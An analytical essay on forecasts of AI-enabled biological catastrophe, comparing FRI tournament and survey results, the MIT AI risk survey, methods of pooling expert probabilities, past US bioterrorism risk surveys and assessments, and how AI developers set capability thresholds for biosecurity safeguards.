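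Doubts that bioweapons are useful to attackers don't explain the tournament's split very well. If the superforecasters gave lower forecasts of catastrophe because they thought nobody would want to use a bioweapon, they should have predicted fewer attacks of every size than the experts did. They predicted fewer attacks that killed more than 1,000 people, but more that killed over 100,000. The experts might have thought that small attacks would be tempting and very large ones self-defeating, but then most of the catastrophic risk they forecast would have to come from something other than deliberate attacks by people.

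Olvera thinks that the public debate leans toward alarm, because the most knowledgeable people work in laboratories and government and seldom write publicly, while advocacy groups have an incentive to emphasize the worst case. Practitioners may be biased the other way, since tighter rules on biology would apply to their own work. The laboratory trial supports their view that the work is hard for beginners. But Olvera expects that automated laboratories could lower the skill needed, and that economic upheaval could increase the number of people who want to do harm.

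### Who agreed to take part

FRI recruited some of the experts for its 2022 tournament through organisations that work on existential risk and through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that pays a lot of attention to catastrophes. In a reply to a reader, FRI said its biorisk experts were probably more worried than, for example, people at the Global Health Security Conference would be. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

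The announcement reports another finding that points the same way. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. If specialist knowledge were the main reason for the experts' pessimism, a biologist should be unusually worried about biology but not about nuclear weapons. A general outlook on catastrophe would produce the pattern FRI found, and so would a belief that powerful AI is coming, since AI could make the other dangers worse.

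Recruitment may also explain why experts and superforecasters gave such similar forecasts in the 2025 survey. FRI drew those experts partly from the faculty of molecular biology laboratories, who have no particular reason to be interested in extinction. But the 2025 question was also much less extreme than the 2022 questions about extinction, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the panel from that of the question. Asking the 2025 experts the 2022 questions would separate the two effects.

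Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on questions about politics and economics that usually resolved within two years, when things mostly stay the same. Expecting little change would have helped them on those questions, but would also make them slow to believe that something unprecedented could happen.

### Why argument didn't close the gap

FRI paid participants for persuading others, but after four months few had changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if people were weighing evidence methodically. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more on distant questions, where they were unlikely to be proved wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts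 only for the long run.

For biology, at least the largest gaps have a simpler explanation. The participants never debated the questions about catastrophe and extinction, because FRI had judged the discussion too dangerous. They could debate whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, and the experts' forecast still ended up more than twice the superforecasters'. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion was spread too thinly across 59 questions, according to his account quoted in Astral Codex Ten.

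Part of the 100-fold gap may come from how people use very small numbers. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that people estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times weaker could matter when the two forecasts are 0.01% and 1%.

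### A survey of AI experts with much higher figures

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, reported much higher probabilities. It asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For the category that includes biological weapons, the experts gave an average probability of 21% for a catastrophic outcome, or 12% if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

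Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with "a one-in-five chance" of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. But the survey defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The category also covered cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, so an expert who expected very costly malware and no biological attack could have answered 21%.

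A probability of 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year, or 15 times the baseline of 0.3% in FRI's 2025 survey. The surveys differ in almost every respect:

| | FRI's 2025 survey | The MIT survey |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Weapons, cyberattacks or mass harm involving AI, with over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or equivalent harm |
| Period | 2028 | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
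| Panel | 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 22 superforecasters | 272 AI experts, of whom between 34 and 163 rated each risk |
| Summary figure | Median | Mean |

Using the mean could by itself explain much of the difference. The five invented answers used earlier to explain the median have a mean of 4.3% and a median of 0.3%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and when experts disagree like this, a few high answers raise the mean a lot.

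The format may have raised the answers too. Participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A participant who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give the catastrophic level 20%, almost exactly the survey's figure for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks, which include discrimination and loss of privacy, at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome even with efforts to reduce the risk. That suggests the scale made very low answers unlikely, though the experts may have been that worried.

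MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also used a different kind of panel, which included risk and governance staff from large companies, people from the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, and university researchers. Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, and some had volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts, and that their panel had no record of accurate forecasting. They also note that tournament forecasts of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

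The survey is useful for its intended purpose of ranking the risks from AI against one another. It doesn't provide a probability of an epidemic, and the 21% and 0.3% figures aren't comparable because the two panels answered different questions.

### Which group has the better record

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. FRI reports that the best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

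The two groups tied overall, but results differed by subject. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
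| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50, and the median expert $3.50.

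Superforecasters have underestimated AI's progress on written tests, which is a reason to think their estimates of AI-enabled biological risk are too low. But they were more accurate than the experts at predicting what novices would achieve with AI in a laboratory, where an attacker would also have to succeed. Neither group's record on these questions is good enough to justify ignoring the other's forecasts.

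FRI also found that accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was significant. It had earlier found that the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe. That is weaker evidence, because predicting what other people think is a different skill from predicting what will happen.

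It is doubtful whether a good short-run record carries over to rare disasters. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. If the yearly risk of an epidemic were 0.3%, a rule that always predicted no epidemic would be right in about 332 years out of 333, but it would not help anyone decide how to prepare for one.

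Waiting will not do much to settle the disagreement either. Superforecasters gave a 99.2% chance that no engineered pathogen would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and experts gave 97%. If none does, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.02, even after 78 years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the tournament began, that this sort of contest suits existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

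More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is how many international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths the World Health Organization will have declared by then. Superforecasters and experts both predicted about two, so the answer will show how well they forecast epidemics but not which group is better at it.

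## Turning many answers into one number

Forecasters in the same group can differ by a factor of hundreds, so a headline figure such as 0.3% depends partly on how the researchers combined the answers. FRI reports medians for its surveys of biological risk, while the MIT survey reported means. Either choice is defensible, but the two can give very different results when answers are this far apart.

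### Median, arithmetic mean and geometric mean

Researchers commonly combine answers using the median, or middle answer, and two kinds of mean. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, so for five people it is the fifth root. For answers of 0.1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05% and the geometric mean is 1%, which is ten times the lower answer and a tenth of the higher one.

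If five experts put the yearly probability of an epidemic at 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3%, the arithmetic mean is about 1.3% and the geometric mean is about 0.2%. The largest of these is about six times the smallest. The table shows what happens when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Change to the panel | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
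| None | 0.3% | 1.27% | 0.21% |
| Highest answer is 20% instead of 5% | 0.3% | 4.27% | 0.27% |
| Lowest answer is 0.00005% instead of 0.005% | 0.3% | 1.27% | 0.08% |
| Lowest answer is 0% | 0.3% | 1.27% | 0% |

Extreme answers at either end don't change the median. High answers raise the arithmetic mean sharply, but very low ones hardly affect it. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers, and a single zero makes it zero whatever the other four people answer. Researchers who use it therefore have to replace zeros with a small number, and the result depends on which one they pick. Replacing the zero in the last row with 0.0001% gives a geometric mean of 0.09%, while using 0.000001% gives 0.04%.

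Statisticians also call the two means linear and logarithmic pooling. Logarithmic pooling includes a correction so that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add to 100%, but for this panel the correction only changes the result from 0.206% to 0.209%.

### Which average suits a decision

Suppose the epidemic would kill a million people, and a minister thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right. Their answers imply 50, 500, 3,000, 10,000 and 50,000 expected deaths a year. The minister should therefore expect the average of these figures, about 12,700 deaths a year. The arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities, 1.27%, gives the same result, while the median gives 3,000.

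The highest answer accounts for almost four fifths of the 12,700. If that expert typed 5% but meant 0.5%, correcting the slip would cut the mean from 1.27% to 0.37%. But if the most optimistic expert raised their answer tenfold, the mean would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. A government that budgets by the arithmetic mean should find out why the highest forecaster gave that answer before it spends the money.

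Whether to use the arithmetic mean depends partly on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. It argues for averaging the probabilities, which gives 5.5%, over the geometric method, which gives about 3.2%. If one expert is right and the other wrong, the 10% has an even chance of being correct, so the geometric method understates the risk.

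The geometric method makes more sense when the experts hold different pieces of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. If one expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, each still gives the third bed about an even chance. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts for the third bed is 49.98%, even though their combined evidence points strongly to it. The geometric method gives it a much higher probability, because it gives more weight to each expert's near-certainty that one bed is empty. It has also typically done better than the arithmetic mean on real forecasts, although those forecasts could be checked against outcomes, and most forecasts of catastrophe cannot.

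Experts on biological risk mostly know the same history and have read the same studies. They disagree about questions such as how many capable people want to cause an epidemic, where one expert's assumption may be right and another's wrong. This is more like the example of the two experts with 1% and 10% than the one about the monster, so the arithmetic mean is probably the better guide to expected deaths. The median still describes a typical expert's view well.

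Equal credence is a strong assumption, though, and the historical record is a reason to relax it. If the yearly risk had been 5% for the past fifty years, the chance of no epidemic in that time would have been about 8%, compared with 86% at a yearly risk of 0.3%. Weighting each of the five answers by the chance of no epidemic it implies reduces the mean from 1.27% to just under 0.4%. This is a principled way to limit the influence of a very high answer, but it works only for forecasts of a risk that has stayed roughly constant. Those fifty years came before AI could coach anyone in a laboratory, so they are little evidence against someone who says 5% because of AI.

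### Disagreement and the precision of a median

A confidence interval for the median measures how much the median could vary depending on whom the researchers happened to recruit, not how much respondents disagree. The interval therefore shrinks as a survey grows, while the spread of answers stays about the same.

The intervals in the table are rough. They are calculated as if the answers had the same median and quartiles as those in FRI's survey on the laboratory trial, and were spread evenly between those points on a logarithmic scale.

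| People asked | 95% confidence interval for the median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | 0.05% to 0.5% | 0.005% to 1% |
| 770 | 0.17% to 0.36% | 0.005% to 1% |
| 7,700 | 0.25% to 0.32% | 0.005% to 1% |

With 7,700 people, the median would look very precise, but a quarter of them would still put the risk below 0.005% and another quarter would put it above 1%. If most of them shared a mistake, such as overestimating how easily novices learn laboratory work, a larger sample would make the median more precise without correcting the mistake.

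Data Colada, a blog about research methods, observes that medians, like any summary statistic, miss the differences between people. A report can make up for this by publishing each person's answer anonymously, which would also let readers calculate whichever average they need.

The spread of forecasts can shrink for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of an outbreak fell into a notably narrower range in the second round, after participants had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They read this as a growing consensus, but participants may have moved toward the group's answers just because they had seen them. Showing half of the panel only the trial's results would have separated the effect of the results from the effect of seeing other people's forecasts.

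### The change in the median and the median change

A group's median forecast can change even when its typical member's forecast doesn't. In FRI's second round, the median forecast of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Only 26 of the 65 people who answered twice lowered their forecast, and the median individual change was zero.

Both figures are correct. The median fell because people near the middle of the group lowered their forecasts, while the median change shows that most people kept or raised theirs. The median also fell among the 15 participants who had best predicted the trial, although eight of them left their forecast unchanged, six lowered it and one raised it.

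The starting point is also uncertain. The post's main text gives 0.3% as the median for all 77 original participants, but a footnote implies that it was 0.2% for the 77 and 0.3% for the 65 who came back. If the footnote is right, leaving out the 12 who didn't return moved the median as much as the trial's results did.

The published rise from 0.3% to 1.5% has the same limitation, since it is also a change in the median. In an extreme case, a median might not move at all even though most of the panel thinks AI is dangerous. Suppose the five imaginary experts also say what the risk would be if AI gained some new capability:

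| | Without the capability | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.005% | 0.05% | 10 times |
| Expert B | 0.05% | 0.25% | 5 times |
| Expert C | 0.3% | 0.3% | none |
| Expert D | 1% | 2% | 2 times |
| Expert E | 5% | 10% | 2 times |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 2 times |

Four of the five experts think the capability would at least double the risk, but comparing the medians would show no effect. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem, because the change in the mean always equals the mean of the individual changes. The mean rises by about 1.2 percentage points, from 1.27% to 2.52%, and Expert E accounts for four fifths of the rise. A survey of AI's effect should ideally report both the median individual change and the change in the mean.

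### Eliciting very small probabilities

All of these methods assume that the answers accurately express what forecasters believe, which is doubtful for very small probabilities. People seldom need to distinguish 0.3% from 0.03% in ordinary life, and small details of a survey form can affect their answers.

Rounding is the simplest problem. If a form accepted only whole percentages, the imaginary panel's answers would become 0%, 0%, 0%, 1% and 5%, and the median would be 0%. If the form's minimum answer were 1%, the median would be 1%.

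Rounding loses information even on ordinary questions. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to match the broad categories that people express in words, and the forecasts became less accurate. The loss didn't depend on including extreme probabilities. Verbal categories lose even more information about rare events. The lowest category in the standard vocabulary of American intelligence analysts, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, so it doesn't distinguish a yearly risk of 1.5% from one of 4%, and 0.3% falls below the scale.

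People who type a probability into an empty box answer 0%, 50% or 100% more often than people who click on a line running from 0% to 100%, especially if they are less comfortable with numbers. A line with a magnifier that enlarges the part someone has clicked also reduces these answers. An answer of 50% sometimes means "I don't know". If Expert E gave 50% for that reason, the panel's arithmetic mean would be over 10%, while its median would stay at 0.3%.

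The wording of a question can greatly change people's answers. In FRI's surveys of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they filled in the blank in "1 in X". For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million.

But FRI changed two things at once. It asked for odds instead of percentages, and it first showed participants ten events with known probabilities, including dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The examples may have taught people what small probabilities look like, or they may have given them small numbers to copy. FRI could separate the effect of the examples from that of the format by giving some people the examples with a percentage form and others the "1 in X" form without the examples.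 The same test would be useful with biologists, since their forecasts are the ones that governments quote.

One way around the difficulty is to ask about a longer period. A constant risk of 0.3% a year is equivalent to about 26% over a century, and people have more practice estimating probabilities of that size. But the conversion only works if the risk stays constant, and the surveys exist because AI may be changing it. The Forecasting Research Institute listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work when it published its 2025 survey.

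### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The averages so far count everyone equally, but researchers can also give more weight to people who have proved more accurate. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes how a pooling method can give each expert a weight that represents how much the person combining the forecasts trusts them. The hard part is choosing the weights without favouring the people one agrees with.

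Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that weights each expert's answers by how well that expert does on a test. Along with the questions of interest, experts answer test questions whose answers the researchers know and the experts don't. For a biosecurity panel, a test question might be how many laboratory-acquired infections a particular country recorded last year. Experts give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each quantity.

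If an expert's ranges are right, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. The calibration score is the probability that someone whose ranges were right would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert did. The table shows the scores for three imaginary experts who each answered 20 test questions.

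| | Below the 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above the 95th percentile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Calibration alone would reward people for giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke's method multiplies the calibration score by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges. It gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff, then takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions. If the three experts gave equally narrow ranges, the first would count about ten times as much as the second, and the third would hardly count at all. The combined result from a panel of dozens can therefore depend almost entirely on two or three people.

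Righetti's reviewers gave ranges in nearly the right format, so Cooke's method could have combined their estimates if Righetti had added test questions. The method suits estimates of quantities, such as the share of science graduates who could make a virus, better than the probability of a single event. An epidemic in 2028 either happens or doesn't, so there is no range to score unless the researchers rephrase the question, for example by asking in how many of 10,000 years like 2028 an epidemic would occur.

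A growing body of research suggests that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to study how to identify skilled forecasters. But this evidence comes from people who predicted geopolitical events and then predicted more of them.

The main objection to using such weights for biological risk is that no test question resembles a catastrophe. Someone can know how many laboratory infections a country recorded and still have no idea how many people want to start an epidemic. Twenty test questions also can't show whether a forecaster's very small probabilities are right. If someone correctly rates 300 unrelated events at 0.3% each, about one should happen. If the true rate is 1.5%, four or five should. Telling these rates apart reliably would take hundreds of questions about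 rare events, and even then a good score would show general skill with small probabilities rather than knowledge of epidemics.

Equal weights are also a judgment, since they treat an expert who failed every test question like one who passed them all, and a test may at least identify people who are overconfident about everything. FRI tried something similar when it selected the 15 people who best forecast the laboratory trial, using a score that rewards both accuracy and informativeness. Parry and colleagues describe the top-20% cutoff as arbitrary, though they also tried others. The trial is about as close to the subject as a test question can get, yet favouring the people who predicted it best lowered the median only from 0.3% to 0.18%. In the imaginary panel, switching from the arithmetic mean to the median makes more than twice as much difference.

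## How governments and AI developers have used expert probabilities

American officials were collecting expert probabilities of biological attack long before AI could troubleshoot an experiment. A senator's survey in 2005, a government risk model in 2006 and an academic survey in 2015 all produced estimates for policymakers, and the first two drew detailed criticism. AI developers strengthen their safeguards mainly in response to tests of what a model can do, and official documents on AI policy seldom give a probability of an epidemic.

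### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions about weapons of mass destruction to 132 specialists in non-proliferation and national security. Eighty-five replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, gives their answers on "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities":

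| Period | Replies | Median | Mean | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next five years | 83 | 10% | 19.7% | 0% and between 80% and 89% |
| Next ten years | 79 | 20% | 32.6% | 0% and 100% |

The survey did not define "numerous", so part of the spread in the answers may come from the wording. A respondent thinking of the five deaths from the 2001 anthrax letters could have answered quite differently from one imagining thousands.

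Lugar chose respondents whose opinions he valued and telephoned some who were slow to reply. Almost four fifths thought their own country spent too little on non-proliferation, and nobody thought it spent too much. The programme that carries Lugar's name secures and destroys Soviet weapons, and more than a quarter of respondents named it or one of its aims as the top priority. Lugar wrote that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll of the entire national security community".

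Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, report that none of the attacks in the survey had happened by the time they wrote, and conclude that the experts predicted poorly. That criticism is fair for the highest estimates. If the risk had been 50% in each five-year period, the chance of getting through four periods without an attack would have been about 6%. But the median expert gave a biological attack a 20% chance over ten years, so a decade without one is only weak evidence against that forecast.

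The absence of attacks doesn't refute the median forecasts, even when all four types of attack are considered together. The median ten-year probabilities were 20% for a nuclear attack, 20% for a biological attack, 15% for a chemical attack and 40% for a radiological attack. If the risks were independent, the chance of no attack of any kind would have been about one in three using the medians and one in five using the means.

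Some of the answers are odd. The median for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, as if the second five years added no risk. On the ten-year biological question, 11 people answered between 50% and 59%, but only three answered between 60% and 69%. Booker and colleagues suspect that many of the 11 answered exactly 50%, perhaps because they had no view.

### How the numbers spread

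Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey between 2005 and mid-2023, including academic papers, theses and material from congressional hearings. They classed 105 as uncritical, although 15 of those raised some concern before using the figures. Of the 94 that quoted specific values, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. Dan Diller, who helped organise the survey, told them that his team had put the percentages first because the press would report them. The team expected the written answers to be more informative, but few people cited those.

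Some citations misstated what the experts had been asked. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a 2005 paper by Pinker on the costs and benefits of defending against attacks. Pinker gives 29.2% as the average probability of a nuclear attack on the United States within a decade, but the survey asked about an attack "somewhere in the world". Anyone who multiplied 29.2% by the damage to an American city would have overstated the benefit of American defences.

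The survey's most quotable figure is Lugar's statement that the combined risk of some attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these numbers came from. They may come from combining the four medians as if the risks were independent, which gives 48% and 67%, but Lugar had warned in the sentence before that the risks were not independent and could not be combined this way. Twenty years later, Righetti cites the survey as one in which experts "estimated a 50% likelihood" of an attack within five years, although none of them was asked for that number.

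A second American forecast has been repeated without its condition. In December 2008, a commission on weapons of mass destruction warned that a terrorist attack with such a weapon was more likely than not by the end of 2013. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes the original sentence, which begins "Unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The abstract of D'Agostino and Martin (2009), *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, omits that clause, so the forecast appears unconditional.

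The condition also made the forecast almost impossible to check. When 2013 passed without such an attack, the commission's supporters could say that governments had acted, and critics could say that the risk had never been so high. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, had already objected that the commission exaggerated the threat. It argued that the fictional exercises behind many predictions of catastrophe used unrealistic assumptions about how diseases behave and left out how hard it would be for terrorists to organise an attack.

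### The 2015 survey in *Science*

In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (*Science*, 2015), Boddie, Watson and colleagues asked roughly sixty specialists for the probability of a large-scale biological attack within ten years. They used the Delphi method, in which people revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers. The mean was 57.5%, and individual answers ranged from 1% to 100%.

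The answers were so far apart that the mean is a poor guide to what specialists believed. An official could have found an expert to support either cutting the biodefence budget or doubling it. The mean of 57.5% is equivalent to about 8% a year, and the lowest answer to 0.1% a year. No attack on that scale was confirmed in the ten years the forecast covered, so anyone who answered 100% was wrong, but someone who answered 57.5% had given this outcome a 42.5% chance.

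Gary Ackerman, one of the co-authors, sat on Righetti's review panel ten years later. Unlike that panel's estimates, the 2015 figures don't show which step of an attack the experts disagreed about.

### The Homeland Security risk assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security used a more elaborate method in its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, first completed in 2006. The assessment compared 28 disease agents to help the government decide which threats to prioritize for funding. The method came from engineers, who use it to estimate how likely a nuclear reactor is to fail. They draw an event tree, in which each branching point is an event with more than one possible outcome, and multiply the probabilities along each path, much as Righetti did later.

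A branching point might be whether a pump starts in a reactor or, in the bioterrorism model, which agent a group chooses or what it attacks. Specialists supplied the probabilities for those choices, and the model combined them with estimates of how many people each attack would harm.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its committee recommended against basing decisions on the results until the department had corrected the problems the committee found. The committee objected mainly that the model treated an intelligent enemy's choices as random events. It recommended that the department consider methods that represent terrorists as choosing between options.

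The committee also criticised the department for presenting each agent's risk as a share of the total. Shares show which agent poses the most risk, but not how large that risk is. An agent with 40% of the risk accounts for four expected deaths a year if the total is ten, and 4,000 if it is 10,000. A ranking is enough to divide a fixed budget, but deciding how large the budget should be requires absolute numbers.

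### Why attackers are harder to forecast than machines

Terrorists can find out about a defence and plan around it, whereas installing a spare pump does not make the original more likely to fail.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of leaving this out of a model. A group is certain to attack with one of two agents, experts say there is an 80% chance that it chooses agent A, and the government is considering a vaccine against A.

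| | Deaths with agent A | Deaths with agent B | Expected deaths if the choice stays 80% A, 20% B | Deaths if the group picks whichever kills more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Vaccine against A | 1,000 | 8,000 | 2,400 | 8,000 |
| Lives the vaccine saves | | | 7,200 | 2,000 |

The experts' 80% may have been a good forecast when they gave it, but it stops being one once the government acts on it. Real groups are less flexible than the last column assumes, since many stick with weapons they know, so the true benefit would probably lie between the two figures. To estimate it, the experts would have to say what the group would do both with and without the vaccine.

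Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that better calibration would not remove the problem. Attackers do their own research before they decide, so they may act on information the defender's experts lack. Even an unbiased, well-calibrated expert could therefore put a low probability on the one route the attackers have found to be easy.

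The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* argues that American assessments of biological threats put too much weight on narrow technical details and too little on the social factors that shape terrorism. It adds that intelligence analysts have only limited and ad hoc contact with scientific advisers. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* similarly argues that officials portrayed mass-casualty bioterrorism as imminent although there was little analysis of who the terrorists would be or what they could do.

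The same difficulty affects the recent forecasts about AI. When FRI asked how far safeguards would lower the risk, the question specified only the safeguards, so participants had to guess how attackers would respond. Someone refused by one company's AI model or by one DNA supplier may try another. Safeguards can also lower the risk more than a model that holds attackers' behaviour fixed implies, if they deter people from trying at all. Righetti's model could allow for this by lowering the share of people who try each year, but someone would still have to guess by how much.

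### What official documents on AI contain

The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from 100 experts, is the closest thing to an official international summary of the evidence. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia summary of the report's findings on biology, describes test scores, the spread of risky tools and the precautions companies have taken. For example, 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and only 3% of 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. The summary gives no probability of an attack or an epidemic. Its figures cover only what exists now, so readers have to judge for themselves how great the danger is.

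The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting legal duties on the most capable models, asks companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm from systemic risks, including biological weapons. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid or a numerical range, so a company can comply without giving a percentage. The code also asks companies to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk, and lets them use surveys and combined forecasts to do so. Companies could use work like that of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) for this, though these estimates concern when capabilities will arrive more than the chance of an epidemic.

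RAND (2026) plans for a worst case. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's strategy for biosecurity in the age of AI, said in a podcast that her team planned for events at least ten times the size of the COVID-19 pandemic. She put that pandemic's confirmed deaths at about 7 million, so the strategy concerns epidemics that kill at least about 70 million people, about 700 times the threshold in FRI's surveys. RAND proposes nine layers of protection, reasoning that an attacker can get around any single one.

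Guerra gave no probability for such an event. She argued that it was plausible because it had happened before, and cited the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. This approach avoids the false precision of the Lugar figures and does not depend on guessing which route an attacker will take, but it doesn't show how much to spend. A worst case justifies some protection, but a ninth layer is worth paying for only if it removes enough risk, and judging that requires an estimate of the risk left after the first eight.

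Other official exercises ask experts for something other than a probability. According to *Using a consensus-based approach to build a threat assessment tool*, the Public Health Agency of Canada asked experts to agree on definitions of "high", "moderate" and "low" threats, and settled each definition once 80% of them accepted it. In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, experts ranked hypothetical biological threats as a basis for policy recommendations. They were most concerned about natural pathogens that emerge on their own, followed by accidental and then deliberate releases of natural pathogens. Such a ranking can guide attention, but it has the same limit as the Homeland Security shares.

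The United Kingdom's National Risk Register places each risk on a grid by impact and likelihood, using five numerical bands for likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. For terrorism and other deliberate threats, officials estimate the likelihood over two years from the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability. The bands are wide enough that officials can often agree on one without agreeing on an exact probability.

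### What triggers developers' safeguards

AI companies have mostly tied their safeguards to capability thresholds, which describe what a model can help people do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and it then needs stronger safeguards before release. The threshold does not include an estimate of the probability that someone will use that help to cause an epidemic.

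In a 2024 post about an early-warning test for AI-assisted biological threats, which Righetti cites, OpenAI wrote that turning test results into a calibrated threshold for risk "turns out to be difficult".

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The extra safeguards included monitoring conversations about biology and acting against accounts that tried to misuse the system.

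Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other unconventional weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, so it activated the protections, including filters for conversations about weapons and tighter controls on access to the model's weights. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, but it still sets its biological thresholds by what a model can help people do.

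A company that says it "can't rule out" that its model has crossed the threshold could see a 5% chance of that or a 60% chance. It can switch on an inexpensive filter without deciding which. The vagueness matters more when the next safeguard is expensive, because outsiders can't tell how much doubt the company thinks is enough to justify it.

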